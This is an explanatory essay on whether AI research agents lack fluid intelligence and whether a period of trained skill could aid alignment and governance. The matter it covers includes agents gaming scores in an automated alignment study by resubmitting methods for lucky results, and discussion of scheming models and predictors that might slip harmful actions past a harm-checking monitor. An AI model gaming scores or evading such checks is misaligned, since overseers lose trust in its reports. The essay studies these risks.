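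The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones too soon. The agent on the personas project had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

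This looks a lot like trained skill without much fluid intelligence. The agents knew how to do each part of the work but not what to do when their plan failed. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor reasoning or an inability to let go of early conclusions. When they gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol with different scaffolding, it made many of the same mistakes, though it did find a real dataset.

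Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. Neither model was GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than Opus 4.8 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

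Companies also don't have to give agents whole projects. A researcher who checked on their work after ten hours could have told either agent to go back to its best idea and test it properly. The agents would then have saved the researcher weeks of engineering, even though they couldn't have finished the project alone.

### A faster assistant or a better researcher

The writer who called weak fluid intelligence great news for safety describes these two possibilities. In the first, AI makes programmers much more productive, but progress still has to wait for expensive experiments and for experts to choose them. After years of hard work, companies might do research ten times as fast. In the second, AI comes to understand the principles of AI research and moves smoothly from being useful to being better at it than anyone. AI could have a real advantage because people have limited working memory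 and poor intuitions about the huge mathematical spaces inside neural networks.

The two failed projects fit the first branch. Mythos Preview's research decisions are weak evidence for the second, because choosing well between options is easier than finding a new idea after the old ones have failed.

The writer expects both branches to lead to AI with superhuman fluid intelligence, probably soon, because research budgets and productivity are growing quickly. The first branch would probably involve many changes in how developers build AI. If one of these changes produced a system that learned from much less data, companies would already have a surplus of data centres to run it on. Rivals might also find such a breakthrough easier to steal, since the most valuable part could be a few secrets about method rather than an enormous trained model.

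Automating AI research may not bring adaptable agents soon. If the missing idea requires a few people to think for a decade, faster programming may not save them much time. Forecasters also disagree widely about how quickly AI development will advance. In August 2025, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave a median chance of 8 percent that progress in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029, and AI experts gave 20 percent. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

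Adaptable agents may arrive without automated research. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply between March and September 2026, while people still led most AI research, at least at Anthropic.

Automated research could still affect whether adaptable agents or mass automation comes first. If it made research on both trained skills and learning methods 3.6 times as fast, advances in the two would arrive in the same order, but a ten-year gap between them would shrink to less than three years. Firms would probably not speed up their adoption of new systems to match, so adaptable agents would be more likely to arrive before mass automation.

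### What would show otherwise

No evidence could disprove a prediction that adaptable AI will arrive "eventually", but developers could test whether automated research is bringing it closer. They could count the examples each new model needs to reach a set standard in a trade its training didn't cover. If that number hardly fell over several years in which AI made research much faster, automation would be speeding up the knowledge loop but doing little for the method loop.

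Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI assistance. If nearly all the gains came from running existing models more efficiently, those gains would probably run out. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra human researchers would help very little without more computing power, extra automated ones would probably help very little too.

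Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers. If those agents also stick with failing approaches, the first branch will look more likely. If an agent instead abandons its plan halfway through and finds an answer the original researchers missed, that would be good evidence for the second branch.

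## Whether the period could be used to strengthen alignment and governance

AI that speeds up research into more capable models can also speed up research into safer ones. The hope for a period of trained skill is that people will use capable but limited systems to improve alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), computer security, forecasting and government before general agents arrive. If they succeed, the period lowers q, the chance of a lasting catastrophe after it ends.

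### Safety work that AI could do

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares two feedback loops. In one, AI labor makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI does more of the same work. In the other, people use AI they can already control to find better methods of control, which lets them safely use more capable AI. Using AI to improve safety works only if the safety loop outpaces the capability loop or gives people the means to slow it down.

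Carlsmith thinks alignment research is the most important job for such AI, but he lists many others. AI could fix security flaws in the world's software, leaving fewer computers for a rogue system to break into. It could also help develop cheap tests for new diseases, or chips with built-in monitoring that shows whether a rival is keeping a promise to limit its AI development.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also recommends tools that help people understand events and reach agreements. Trained skill may be enough for some of these. For example, if two AI companies are negotiating over five safety measures, each with ten possible versions, a program could search all 100,000 possible agreements for one that both companies prefer to no agreement. An assistant that helps a government understand a fast-moving crisis would need much more fluid intelligence, because such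 a crisis may have few precedents.

Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but still unable to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can delay AI development for only a limited time, he suggests doing so during this period, when AI can help make the most of the delay. He is also skeptical of plans to race toward dangerous capabilities and stop at the last second.

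Weak general reasoning should raise b, because it makes scheming harder. It may also raise a if the most important safety problems are unfamiliar. The period of trained skill would then be fairly safe but of little use for solving those problems.

One reader objected that companies differ in how capable their AI is and in how capable an AI they can use safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications to keep the model simple. These differences matter in practice, because a careful company that uses half its AI labor for safety may achieve little if a rival uses nearly all of its AI labor to increase capability.

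### An AI that only predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to get much of this help from AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions about the world without trying to change it. People could use it for research, as a check on AI agents, and eventually to help build more capable AI safely. It resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but Bengio's team has tried to explain how to train such a system without giving it hidden goals.

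Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design. Software first rewrites most of the training text as records of what people said. A chatbot trained on a swindler's letters may learn to write like a swindler, whereas Scientist AI should treat the letters as evidence of how swindlers behave. It then learns to estimate how probable a statement y is in a context x, given all its data D:

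Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D).

Its training never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody reads it, so the system has no incentive to learn to influence people.

A separate program can use these predictions to check an agent's actions. The program compares how likely some harm H would be with the action and without it, and blocks the action if

log-odds(H with the action) − log-odds(H without it) > α,

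where α is a limit that people set. If the action would raise the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the difference is about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block it.

A predictor could get dangerous actions past this check only by underestimating harm on many different questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors would do so and that nothing in the training favors them. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if their assumptions hold.

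The proof does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. Such mistakes are a serious problem if the predictor has weak fluid intelligence, because it might wrongly predict that an unfamiliar action is harmless. The paper also states what the rewriting software has to achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing power for training and testing the main components. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin. LawZero can now test its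 ideas at a much larger scale, but it has yet to show that an honest predictor can keep up with the agents it is meant to check.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether AI can already do some alignment research. The study gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults of language models to correct, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the score with the others.

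If s₀ is the untrained model's score on a benchmark and s is the trained model's score, the method has closed

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

of the gap to a perfect result. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no difference on one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

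For each of the ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the faults in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and choosing the best of that many favors lucky attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents could be worth using even if most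 of their ideas were worse.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to Carlsmith's safety loop, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on tests for the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The result is only weak evidence about faults outside those ten.

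### Known faults and unfamiliar ones

This research suited trained skill because other people had already identified each fault, built tests for it and published methods that helped. When the fault was agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, which built on an earlier paper. In a single trial on that fault, removing the agents' review of earlier research lowered the share of the gap they closed from 29 to 21 percent.

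An unfamiliar fault has no test yet. For example, a purchasing agent might learn over several months to make its employer's suppliers dependent on it. The automated researchers would have no score to improve until somebody noticed this and worked out how to measure it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on the faults of earlier models to predict the faults of the next generation. This might work while models change gradually, but a new kind of AI would have few relevant predecessors.

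Experiments may also take longer. One processor can test 144 methods in three days if each test takes 30 minutes, but only one if a fault takes three days of work to appear. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore advance more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automation could also make people too confident, because automated researchers could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe, even if none of them is scheming. Training them on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

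The automated researchers' conclusions may also depend on shared assumptions. If people start out thinking there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, and ten independent papers each halve the odds, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the probability is about 5 percent. In most sciences, later work can correct such an error, but in alignment research, people might release a dangerous model first.

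Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Investigators can recognize this cheating because the rules and the score are clear. They would find it much harder to catch an agent that slightly exaggerated what ten papers showed about a future model.

### Would the methods transfer?

If today's language models remain poor at learning from little experience, companies will have a strong reason to look for a different kind of AI. Safety methods built for language models might not work on it. For example, overseers who had learned to find signs of deception in a model's written reasoning couldn't use that skill if the new system didn't reason in words.

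Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem that doesn't depend on a new kind of AI. Researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people, and the methods may fail on stronger ones. It is encouraging that Chen and colleagues' methods worked on larger models, but those were still language models, and much less capable than the agents that designed the training.

Some safety measures should transfer to later AI systems much better than others. A training recipe may work only for one network, but secure software is useful however an attacker thinks, and so is an inspector's right to enter a laboratory, whatever is being built there. A period of automation without fluid intelligence could therefore be valuable even if most of its technical alignment work became obsolete, as long as people also used the time to improve security and institutions.

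The new kind of AI may also be more like present models than this objection implies. GPT-6 Astra became much better at unfamiliar games when it had better memory, without any change to its network. If adaptable agents develop from present models in this way, more of today's safety work should apply to them, but there will be less time to do that work.

### What accumulates during a delay

A delay also gives companies time to build an overhang of chips. If a new kind of agent needed 100 chips to run, a company with a million chips could run 10,000 copies on the first day. If the agent arrived five years later, and the company had doubled its chips every year by building data centres for AI services, it could run 320,000.

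The new agents could also use the services. Even an agent that plans badly on its own could be dangerous with access to excellent planning and forecasting services. Better services would help such an agent more than they would help people, who can already plan reasonably well. Without the services, the first general agents might plan badly, and their failures would give people some warning.

Developers could make the jump smaller by building agents sooner, before the services get too good, but this would leave less time for safety work, and companies would probably go on improving the services anyway. People could also use the same planning tools and chips for defense. The overhang is most dangerous if agents can put these resources to use much faster than institutions can.

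### When a delay helps

Whether the period lowers q depends on four things. Let d be the risk if general agents arrive directly, S the share of that risk that the safety work done during the period would remove if all of it transferred, t the share that does transfer, and J the extra risk from a more sudden arrival. Then

q = d(1 − tS) + J.

The delay lowers the later risk only if dtS is greater than J. A longer delay can increase both, because it allows more safety work but also a larger overhang.

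Suppose the risk with no delay (d) is 20 percent, safety work halves the remaining removable risk every three years, and an overhang adds one percentage point of risk each year. If 80 percent of the safety work transfers, the risk after a delay (q) is 15 percent at three years and about 16 percent at ten. If only 40 percent transfers, q is 19 percent at three years and about 23 percent at ten, which is worse than no delay. With these numbers, better transfer lowers the risk, while extending the delay from three years to ten raises it.

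The reduction in q must also offset the dangers of the period itself. If the period carries the 5 percent risk assumed earlier, q must be below about 16 percent. A three-year delay achieves this with good transfer but not with poor transfer.

A delay also does not produce S unless somebody does the work, and Carlsmith worries that companies will spend too little on it. As of late 2025, companies that planned to use AI for safety research had not committed any particular share of their AI labor to it.

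### How people have used the time so far

The speed of AI development became a public issue within the industry in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies addressed it in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

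By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun work on a standards body, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee but has no legal force.

Evaluators and auditors should be able to keep working if a company adopts a new kind of AI. How much they reduce the risk depends on whether they can delay a release. A company that has signed a voluntary accord can still ignore its auditor, and delay may become more expensive as companies acquire more investors. An interviewer in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* points out that Anthropic recently became the first big AI laboratory to sell shares to the public.

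Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI, and in October 2026 he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. His advice partly conflicts with Carlsmith's plan, which needs people who care about safety to direct the best AI systems. If many of these researchers left, nonprofits such as LawZero could hire them, but fewer people inside the companies would argue for spending AI labor on alignment.

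Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him as expecting the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The two countries were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

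Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the two agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The same week, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

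Without a text, what counts as involvement is unclear. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's choice of target is involved but may have no real control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The incident channel is more specific and may be more useful. A government could use it to report a malfunction in its own automated system before the other side mistook the malfunction for an attack.
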